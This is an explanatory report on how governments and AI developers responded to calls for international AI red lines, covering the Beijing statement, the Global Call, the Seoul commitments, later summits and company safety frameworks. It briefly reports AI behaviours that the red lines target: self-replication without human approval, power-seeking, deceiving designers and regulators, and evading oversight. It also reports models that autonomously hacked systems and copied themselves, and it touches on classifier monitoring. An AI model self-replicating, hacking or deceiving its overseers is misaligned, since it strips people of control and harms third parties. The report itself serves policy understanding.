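# How governments and AI developers have responded to calls for international AI red lines

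## Red lines, thresholds and the calls for an international agreement

A red line for artificial intelligence (AI) is a limit that nobody may cross, whatever the benefit. It can concern what an AI system does, what it is capable of, or what people use it for. An international red line is one that states have agreed on among themselves. Since 2024, scientists, former heads of state and campaign groups have asked governments for such an agreement. The best-known appeal, launched in September 2025, called for one by the end of 2026. As of early December 2026, no binding agreement on red lines existed, but governments and companies had produced pledges, summit declarations, UN resolutions, national laws, and a line of communication between the US and Chinese governments for AI incidents.

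### Prohibitions and triggers

The idea of red lines comes from arms control. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a technical workshop, points out that the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines all rest on the view that some risks call for a ban rather than careful management. The organisers of the 2025 *Global Call for AI Red Lines* apply that view to AI, defining red lines as internationally agreed prohibitions on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances".

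A threshold is a stated level of capability or risk that triggers a duty. The duty may be to stop, but it may equally be to add a safeguard and carry on. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish three kinds by what they measure. ("Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.)

- Compute thresholds count the calculations that went into training a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places stricter duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.
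- Capability thresholds describe what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon.
- Risk thresholds state how likely a given harm may be. US aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour.

Koessler and her co-authors think risk thresholds are the most principled of these, but advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "if-then commitments" for the resulting policies, under which a developer takes specified measures if a model has a specified capability.

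Self-replication shows the difference between a red line and a threshold. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings, proposed a red line in their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It said that an AI system must not be able to copy or improve itself unless a human explicitly approves and helps. This is strict because it rules out the ability as well as the act. Anthropic treated the same ability as a threshold. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the company's safety policy at first listed autonomous replication as a trigger for a stronger package of safeguards, known as ASL-3. A model that could copy itself would have needed more protection, but Anthropic could have continued developing it. In 2024 the company downgraded the trigger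 to a "checkpoint" that did not require ASL-3, and in 2026 it removed replication from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* put autonomous replication among the company's "research categories", which are areas that could lead to severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for tracking.

Experiments have since demonstrated this ability. In one from 2025, an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B, replicated itself with a 70% success rate when it had direct access to the target machine. Experiments in the 2026 paper combined autonomous hacking with copying everything the model needs to run. Under the Beijing wording, a model that can do this without human approval has already crossed the red line. Under Anthropic's current policy, the ability no longer triggers the ASL-3 safeguards.

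People use "red line" and "threshold" inconsistently. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, describes red lines as proposals to trigger large responses "at a particular threshold", which describes a threshold. Journalists use "internal red lines" to mean conditions in a company's policy. The organisers of the Global Call cite company frameworks as places where red lines are already taking shape. So a document's use of either term doesn't reliably show whether it forbids anything.

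The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by Stuart Russell and other members of one of its councils, separates unacceptable uses of AI from unacceptable behaviours by AI systems. A ban on a use constrains people, and the law typically enforces it by punishing them afterwards, whereas a ban on a behaviour constrains the system, so regulators can ask for evidence of compliance before anyone deploys it. The council members want red lines to be clear, obviously justified and universal, but concede that several of their own examples fall short. For instance, "No advising on weapons of mass destruction" is hard to define because what counts as effective advice depends on what the user already knows.

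Self-replication makes a clearer red line. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, contrasts it with "power-seeking", where a regulator would have to decide whether a system that gathers computing resources for a harmless task has broken the rule. But one researcher in the interview study complained that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the abstract danger behind it.

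Governments have so far legislated mostly on uses of AI, although the international debate is largely about capabilities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 90 prohibitions on uses, 24 on capabilities and 13 on outcomes. Only a fifth of the capability prohibitions are binding.

### What governments were asked for

The Beijing statement came out of a two-day meeting on 10 and 11 March 2024. Its participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Besides unapproved replication or improvement, IDAIS proposed to rule out four things:

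- AI systems that act to increase their own power and influence unduly
- substantial help with designing weapons of mass destruction
- autonomous cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm
- systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross one of the other lines

The signatories also proposed ways to enforce the red lines. Governments would register models and training runs above certain compute or capability levels. Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their domestic rules met a common standard. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines. The statement was not binding on any government. On the second day, the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' own account,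 *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

The Global Call followed on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. It is managed by two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. The signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make those lines operational, "with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations had signed at the launch, and the campaign later counted more than 300 people and 90 organisations. Eleven of the signatories are former heads of state or ministers. Some work at companies that an agreement would constrain, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton.

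The Global Call does not list red lines for governments to adopt. Its organisers give examples, such as AI control of nuclear launches and systems that nobody can switch off, but they endorse none in particular and leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. In workshops after the launch, participants repeatedly raised six areas: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. Leaving the list open probably helped to gather so many signatures, but it also gave governments no text to accept or refuse.

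The headline demand is for an agreement with working enforcement by the end of 2026, but the organisers' suggested next steps are much more modest. They write that by that date, states could initiate a General Assembly resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or a group of willing states could issue a ministerial statement that launches talks on a treaty. The treaty would come later, with a list of prohibitions, auditable verification and an independent body to oversee it. Governments could therefore take the suggested steps by the deadline without agreeing to any prohibitions.

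In late November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, or by late November 2027, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

### The forms a response can take

Responses to these appeals come in five forms, here in rising order of obligation.

A company pledge is the lightest kind of commitment. The company writes it and can change it, and unless a law gives it force, outsiders can do little about a breach beyond criticising the company or taking their business elsewhere. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a "voluntary framework". The policy includes recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally, because a developer that paused alone might let less careful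 rivals take the lead. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Companies also make pledges collectively. Sixteen made the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and in September 2026 AI executives signed what Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) described as a "morally binding" accord. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) notes, in the case of robotics, that self-imposed rules have the advantage that they can apply worldwide, regardless of jurisdiction, but warns that they may give no firm legal basis for holding violators to account.

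In a political declaration, leaders or ministers endorse a text without taking on a legal obligation. Other governments and a signatory's own parliament and voters can criticize it for ignoring the declaration, but no court will enforce the text. Two examples are the leaders' call of September 2026 and the Paris Declaration of November 2026, which companies also signed. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission used the September call to ask for mandatory testing of frontier AI.

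A UN General Assembly resolution is a recommendation to member states and, like a declaration, does not legally bind them. But it is adopted by a body to which nearly every state belongs, and later negotiators can build on it. The Global Call's organisers cite the Assembly's 2005 declaration on human cloning as a case where such a text set a norm.

National law is the first form that can compel companies to comply. A legislature sets the rule, and regulators or courts can enforce it, though only within their jurisdiction. EU law works in a similar way across the member states. A legally binding rule is not necessarily a red line, however. The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright, while California's Senate Bill 53, which is also binding, sets a duty to assess and disclose. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes the bill as requiring developers to assess catastrophic risks, such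 as events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and to publish how they will mitigate them.

A binding agreement creates obligations under international law and usually takes the form of a treaty. A treaty binds the states that join it, which can enforce it against one another by the means it provides. It normally affects companies only through the domestic laws that states pass to implement it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own verification body, which has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The Mine Ban Treaty went ahead without the largest military powers and does not bind them. The Council of Europe already has a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024. It obliges its parties to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but the Global Call's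 organisers call it "essentially technology-neutral", and it sets no capability limits for frontier models.

### Four tests

Since legal force and content vary independently, the form of a document settles only part of the matter. Four questions cover the rest:

1. Does the text prohibit anything?
2. Who sets the limit?
3. Who checks whether anyone has crossed it?
4. What follows a breach?

Practical discussions of limits on AI raise much the same questions. In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, an opinion piece for Newsweek, Fauchet (2026) asks what exactly the limits are, how anyone would enforce them, and whether companies, governments or an independent body should monitor compliance.

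OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. This is a condition that enough safeguards will satisfy. The rule for the higher "Critical" level in cybersecurity, as quoted by the Global Call's organisers, comes closer to a prohibition, requiring OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. However, OpenAI decides when it has met this requirement and can resume development. The company also sets the levels, and a group of its own leaders oversees the framework.

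In July 2026 OpenAI models autonomously hacked another company. Safety experts said the models may have entered a risk category in which OpenAI's own policy required drastic action (Nolan, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*, 2026). In August OpenAI disclosed that a forthcoming system might have reached the critical level for cybersecurity, and that the company was rewriting its safety framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI may have had good technical reasons for the rewrite, but a company bound by a statute or a treaty could not have changed the rule on its own. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds but still regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to define them.

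Detecting violations is a weak point even where governments have written rules. In the survey of twenty jurisdictions, only two fifths of the capability prohibitions specify any way to do it.

### Chronology

| Date | Event | Form |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, United Kingdom; Bletchley Declaration | Political declaration |
| March 2024 | Beijing consensus statement | Scientists' appeal |
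| March 2024 | First UN General Assembly resolution devoted to AI | UN resolution |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Company pledge |
| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Political declaration |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | Law |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI opens for signature | Treaty |
| February 2025 | AI Action Summit; Paris summit statement | Political declaration |
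| August 2025 | General Assembly sets up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI | UN resolution |
| September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | Campaign appeal |
| September 2025 | California enacts Senate Bill 53 | Law |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, India | Summit |
| September 2026 | Leaders' call on control of frontier AI | Political declaration |
| September 2026 | United States and China agree to set up an incident channel | Bilateral arrangement |
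| September 2026 | AI executives' accord after a White House meeting | Company pledge |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Declaration | Political declaration, also signed by companies |
| November 2026 | UN Secretary-General asks for a global framework within a year | Appeal |
| 31 December 2026 | Global Call's target date for an agreement | Deadline |

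## The Seoul commitments of 2024 and what became of them at later summits

The British and South Korean governments hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, ten weeks after scientists proposed red lines in Beijing. On the first day, sixteen companies promised in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to set limits on the risks from their own models. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union said they would work on shared limits. Both groups were working towards the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a safety framework. Neither of the summit declarations that governments have since signed in Paris and New Delhi includes the shared limits.

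### What the companies promised

The company text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight clauses, all of them voluntary:

- **Clause I.** Companies assess the risks of their frontier models across the whole life of a model, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work.
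- **Clause II.** They set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also monitor how close a model is to a threshold, explain how they chose it and give examples of situations that would be intolerable.
- **Clause III.** They explain how they will keep risk within the thresholds, for instance by changing how a model behaves or by protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft.
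- **Clause IV.** They state in advance what they will do if a model's risks reach a threshold. They continue only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below it. "In the extreme", they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can achieve that.
- **Clauses V and VI.** They keep improving these methods and assign staff and money to them.
- **Clauses VII and VIII.** They publish how they are carrying out the commitments, and explain what part outsiders play in checking them.

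The preamble adds the deadline: each company would publish a safety framework by the summit in France.

Clause IV comes closest to a red line, and it covers development as well as release, but it bans no capability. A company may build a model that could help someone make a biological weapon if it judges its safeguards good enough. The company itself sets the threshold and estimates the remaining risk. The preamble also allows companies' approaches to "evolve", as long as they publish their reasons. And since the commitments define frontier AI relative to the most advanced models, a signatory whose models trail the leaders can argue that none of its models are covered.

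The commitments give governments an advisory role but no veto. Companies should consider the results of any tests by their home governments, defined as those of the countries where they have their headquarters. They should also share details too sensitive to publish with these governments or an appointed body. Thresholds "should be defined with input from trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate". The UK government used firmer wording in a press release, announcing that developers "will take input" from governments and AI safety institutes when setting thresholds.

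Under clause II, companies' thresholds should also "align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". If states agreed on red lines, signatory companies based in those states would already have accepted that their thresholds should align with those red lines. This would not apply to companies whose home governments stayed out of the agreement.

### Who signed, and who joined later

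Nine of the first sixteen signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), and Zhipu.ai (China).

The British government added four companies to the list of signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. MLex (2025) reported that they were the American companies Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI. This brought the total to twenty signatories, three of them Chinese.

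DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers, were still absent from the Seoul commitments in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a domestic alternative, a set of commitments by 17 Chinese firms that closely resembles the Seoul text. The firms promised to test models for severe threats, disclose the models' capabilities and limitations, and set up internal safety structures.

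### What the ministers promised

In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), governments wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which the risk from frontier AI "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could create such risks. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

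The ministers planned to prepare proposals, but nobody committed to adopting them. The press made the plan sound stronger. Computer Weekly's headline, *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*, used the term "red lines", although the ministers did not use it and their statement does not prohibit anything.

The ministers named some dangerous capabilities. A model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by replicating and adapting "without explicit human approval or permission". This list overlaps considerably with the Beijing scientists' list, which also covered weapons of mass destruction, deception and unapproved replication. It omits cyberattacks, which the scientists had included, and also nuclear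 weapons and help for states' own weapons programmes. The larger difference is that the scientists wanted to rule out the items on their list, while the ministers recognised that theirs "could" pose severe risks.

The 27 countries were Australia, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. China did not join, as the law firm Freshfields pointed out at the time. It also did not join the separate Seoul Declaration, which the leaders of ten countries and the EU had agreed to the day before. The only Chinese promise about thresholds in May 2024 therefore came from a company, Zhipu.

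### How many companies kept their promise

The companies had until the opening of the Paris summit on 10 February 2025 to publish their policies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a list of those published. Its entry for 8 February names eight companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The entry introduces the names with "including", so the list may not be complete. It counts xAI although the company had published only a draft, which covered unspecified future models. Dataconomy reported that xAI then missed its own deadline of 10 May for the final version.

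The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test the week after the summit. It found that ten of the original sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, which had published documents, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitments. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-minus. These are one advocacy group's grades, but they show how much the count depends on whether publishing a document is enough.

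By December 2025 the number of frameworks had risen to twelve, with Cohere, Magic, Naver and Nvidia added to the earlier eight. Ten of the original sixteen signatories and two of the four late joiners had now published one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR did not count IBM's summary of its existing governance practices or Samsung's framework for AI that runs on its devices among the twelve.

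None of the three Chinese signatories is among the twelve. The evidence on Zhipu, now called Z.ai, conflicts. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute recorded its framework as published, with implementation in progress. Eight months later, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that the company had no published framework, which agrees with METR. The earlier entry was probably a mistake, or referred to a document that would not normally count as a framework. More than a year after the deadline, the index also recommended that Mistral publish a full framework.

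A published framework fulfils clauses II and IV only if it contains what those clauses require. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares the contents of the twelve frameworks. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight give conditions for halting development. Only six of the twenty signatories had all three elements: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This count is slightly harsh, since the commitments allow thresholds based on something other than capabilities, but clause IV still requires both halting conditions, and no other company had both.

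Even the published promises are hard to check, although the Seoul text said that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model had breached a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the same number of frameworks and found many commitments too vague to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would have scored 54%, three times the median.

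By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some made a pause depend on what competitors did. All four are among the six companies with complete frameworks. The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that several of the institute's reviewers share that concern, but the changes appear in the companies' own published policies.

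It is unclear whether these changes broke the Seoul commitments, which do not assign anyone to decide. Clause IV makes no exception for a company whose rivals press ahead, which suggests that the changes were a breach, but the preamble allows approaches to evolve, which suggests otherwise.

### What governments signed in Paris and New Delhi

The Paris summit statement of February 2025 neither sets nor proposes thresholds, and it includes no plan to produce them later. In its only sentence about Seoul, AI Action Summit (2025) commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and notes the "voluntary commitments launched there". Its stated priorities are access to AI, openness, innovation, jobs, sustainability and international coordination. The only specific risk the signatories promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity".

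Transformer's *Leaked* reported the omission days before the summit. It published a draft with the same paragraph on safety and noted that discussion of the promised thresholds was "entirely absent". Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI called the draft a "wasted opportunity". Transformer attributed the neglect of catastrophic risks to the summit's leadership, headed by Anne Bouverot, who had dismissed such risks as "science fiction".

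A commentary on the site of eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, welcomed the summit's turn from speculative long-term risks to jobs, innovation and the public good. It also read the verb "note" as a deliberate demotion of the safety commitments, close to ignoring them. That reading is doubtful, because the leaders at Seoul had used the same verb for the same commitments in the Seoul Declaration, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In Paris, governments retreated more clearly from their own promise, which the statement does not mention.

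Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed the Paris statement, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom did not, for reasons discussed in later sections. Of the 27 countries behind the Seoul Ministerial Statement, 21 signed in Paris. The other six were the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Most of the governments that had planned to have proposals ready by Paris therefore signed a text that contained none.

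A year later, the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi moved further away from the subject. It does not mention Seoul, thresholds or red lines, and it does not use the words "risk" or "safety". A short passage on "Secure and Trusted AI" recognises the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy frameworks, and adds that it "remains important" to better understand the "potential security aspects". The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration. Outside this passage, the text deals mainly with access to computing resources, economic growth, science, skills and energy.

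The New Delhi Declaration attracted far more governments. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and organisations when the declaration was released, including the United States and China. Late additions brought the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Two of the 91 are organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The United Kingdom and Russia also endorsed the declaration.

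| Text | Signatories | China | United States | United Kingdom | On thresholds or red lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | No | Yes | Yes | Plan to develop proposals on thresholds |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Yes | No | No | Nothing; notes earlier voluntary commitments |
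| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and one UN agency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing |

Of these, only the New Delhi declaration was signed by both the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based. It also has the least to do with limits, so its wide support is not evidence of support for red lines. This does not prove that governments removed the subject to win signatures, since the French and Indian hosts had priorities of their own.

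### Did Seoul move threshold-setting from states to companies?

Much of this history fits the view that Seoul shifted the setting of thresholds from states to companies. The companies wrote that they "will" set thresholds by a fixed date, while the ministers stated an "ambition" to develop proposals. The companies' promise led to a dozen frameworks, but nothing came of the ministers' ambition in the next two summit texts. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, required large developers to describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", which leaves the choice of thresholds to the company.

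Companies began publishing their own risk thresholds in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, after METR had introduced the idea. The summit spread the practice from a handful of companies to many. States had few thresholds to give up at Seoul, and they kept the power to set them. The EU's AI Act, which includes a compute threshold for general-purpose models, entered into force about ten weeks after the summit.

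On a rival reading, Seoul was a first step towards common thresholds, and company policies were to fill the gap until governments agreed. The two texts support this reading, since both referred to the upcoming Paris summit, where governments could have compared the companies' first frameworks with their own proposals. Clause II's phrase about international agreements also makes most sense if the drafters thought that relevant agreements might follow.

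Some who welcomed the commitments took them this way. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), Yoshua Bengio said that regulation would have to follow, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wanted international agreement on "red lines". The British government's position was less clear. Computer Weekly asked the responsible department when it would push for mandatory commitments and whether voluntary ones were enough, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". There was reason to ask, because three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release had reportedly not yet done so.

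Interpreting the Seoul commitments as a first step better fits what was agreed in May 2024. But governments took no second step at either of the later summits, which left companies to set the thresholds largely by default.

Experts still want governments involved. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), published by the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, concludes that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and government authorities to enforce them. It warns that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold.

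By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, a pause under these proposals would take effect only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on identical and verifiable terms. The proposals did not define what would trigger a pause, a question close to the one ministers in Seoul had planned to answer before February 2025.

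## Company threshold policies as a substitute for government red lines

At Seoul, governments planned to work out shared thresholds, but they never produced them, so the most detailed limits on frontier models are those developers have written for themselves. By late 2026, models had reached several of the developers' thresholds, and developers usually responded by adding safeguards and then releasing the models. The companies had also loosened some of their rules. By then, leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies with the most developed policies, were proposing limits that would also apply to their competitors.

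### How a safety framework works

A company writing a safety framework starts with a type of catastrophe, such as a biological weapons attack, and identifies a capability that would make it much more likely. The company sets a threshold for that capability and tests whether its models reach it. If a model does, the company must have certain safeguards in place before continuing, and someone at the company decides whether those safeguards are good enough.

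Evaluators cannot directly test whether a model would enable a novice to build a weapon, so they ask it questions about laboratory work or compare how well people do on harmless stand-in tasks with and without its help. Anthropic at first prescribed some of its testing methods and tested every three months. In October 2024 it replaced the prescribed tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold, and it extended the testing interval to six months. In the version of its policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic writes that it cannot give much detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has reached the threshold.

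A threshold often takes effect when a company can no longer rule out that a model has the relevant capability, which is why Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. OpenAI's August finding on cybersecurity rested on the same kind of doubt. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a few days of results from its Astra model had left the company unable to rule out the "Critical" level. Counting doubt against a model is cautious, but the company still judges how much doubt is enough. The finding did not stop OpenAI from later releasing models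 under the Astra name.

Some safeguards stop customers from misusing a model, and others stop thieves from copying its weights, which would let them retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Anthropic's ASL-3 package includes classifiers, which are separate models that screen prompts and answers and block dangerous ones. It also includes exemptions for vetted users, payments to people who report ways around the classifiers, and security controls. One design in the company's 2024 plans had a small model scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one.

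The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind leave the final decision to company insiders and give no government a veto. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with development or deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of the company's directors. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body must approve a documented safety case before a model is broadly deployed, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use.

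### One threshold in five frameworks

Most developers' frameworks cover a model that could substantially help a novice cause mass harm with a chemical or biological weapon. The comparison below uses five frameworks. Four are Anthropic's policy (version 3.4, July 2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025, which OpenAI was rewriting as of August 2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025). The fifth is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (July 2025) from two Chinese organisations, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation.

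| Framework | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 protections or better ones |
| OpenAI | "High": the model gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | No deployment until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
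| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability level": the model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | Internal approval of a safety case before broad deployment; stronger security for the weights |
| Meta | "High": the model significantly helps someone towards an attack scenario. "Critical": it would uniquely enable one | High: no release until the risk falls. Critical: development stops |
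| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | "Yellow line": an early warning. "Red line": an intolerable level of risk | Yellow: stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Red: development or deployment stops |

Anthropic's example of a novice is someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, and OpenAI's definition is similar. The companies differ more on what they compare the model's help with. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, so its threshold stays fixed as AI improves. Meta asked whether its model would "uniquely" enable an attack, which makes the answer depend on what else is available. If a rival had already released an equally helpful model, Meta could release its own without reaching its critical threshold.

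In April 2026 Google DeepMind introduced "tracked capability levels", which trigger a proportionate assessment and safeguards before its main threshold, when a risk is significant but not yet critical (Google DeepMind, 2025, since updated). According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the changes, the company also raised its security standard for misuse risks. The new standard combines level 2 on a scale devised by RAND, an American research institute, with added protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or terrorist groups.

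The Shanghai framework uses the vocabulary closest to that of the international debate. Its "red line" is still a threshold in the sense used here, because it marks a level of risk at which a developer should stop, and the developer has to measure that level. In 2025, the laboratory's researchers tested recent models and found that none had crossed a red line, but they could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

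Anthropic's next threshold shows that a company's plans can fall far short of what it thinks is necessary. The threshold covers a model that could stand in for one of the few hundred specialists able to develop a new weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends to the whole industry. It recommends that even a well-resourced team should be unlikely to get past the safeguards or steal the weights, which would probably require security at RAND's level 4. For its own part, Anthropic promises to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses and to share what it learns about likely attacks with policymakers.

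Anthropic and OpenAI have already acted on their thresholds for the novice case. Anthropic has applied ASL-3 since May 2025, and OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology that July. Both companies released the models in question with added safeguards. The Beijing scientists had wanted to rule out AI systems that substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. A defender of the companies could argue that they have respected the aim of that red line, because a well-guarded model does not give a novice this help. That argument depends on the safeguards holding. Anthropic expects them to, but writes that it "cannot make guarantees" in a world of "continually adaptive attackers".

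### How outsiders have scored the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues made the most detailed assessment so far, in the 2025 study that found many commitments too vague to check. They graded twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria fall into four groups, covering how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the process. Scores ran from 8% to 35%, with a median of about 18%. This is a demanding standard because AI developers have almost none of the failure data that aviation and nuclear power have gathered over decades, so a low score partly reflects the immaturity of the field. That immaturity does not excuse vague commitments, which companies could fix by writing them more clearly.

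METR also compared twelve policies, listing what each contains without grading its quality. It found that all twelve companies explained how they would update their policies, and nine said how often they would run their tests. Only seven addressed capability elicitation, which means trying hard enough to bring out everything a model can do. A company that tests half-heartedly may miss capabilities that would put its model over a threshold.

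For the Future of Life Institute's broader AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts grades what companies do as well as what they publish. No company scored above a C-plus in the December 2025 edition. The July 2026 edition found that four leading developers had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

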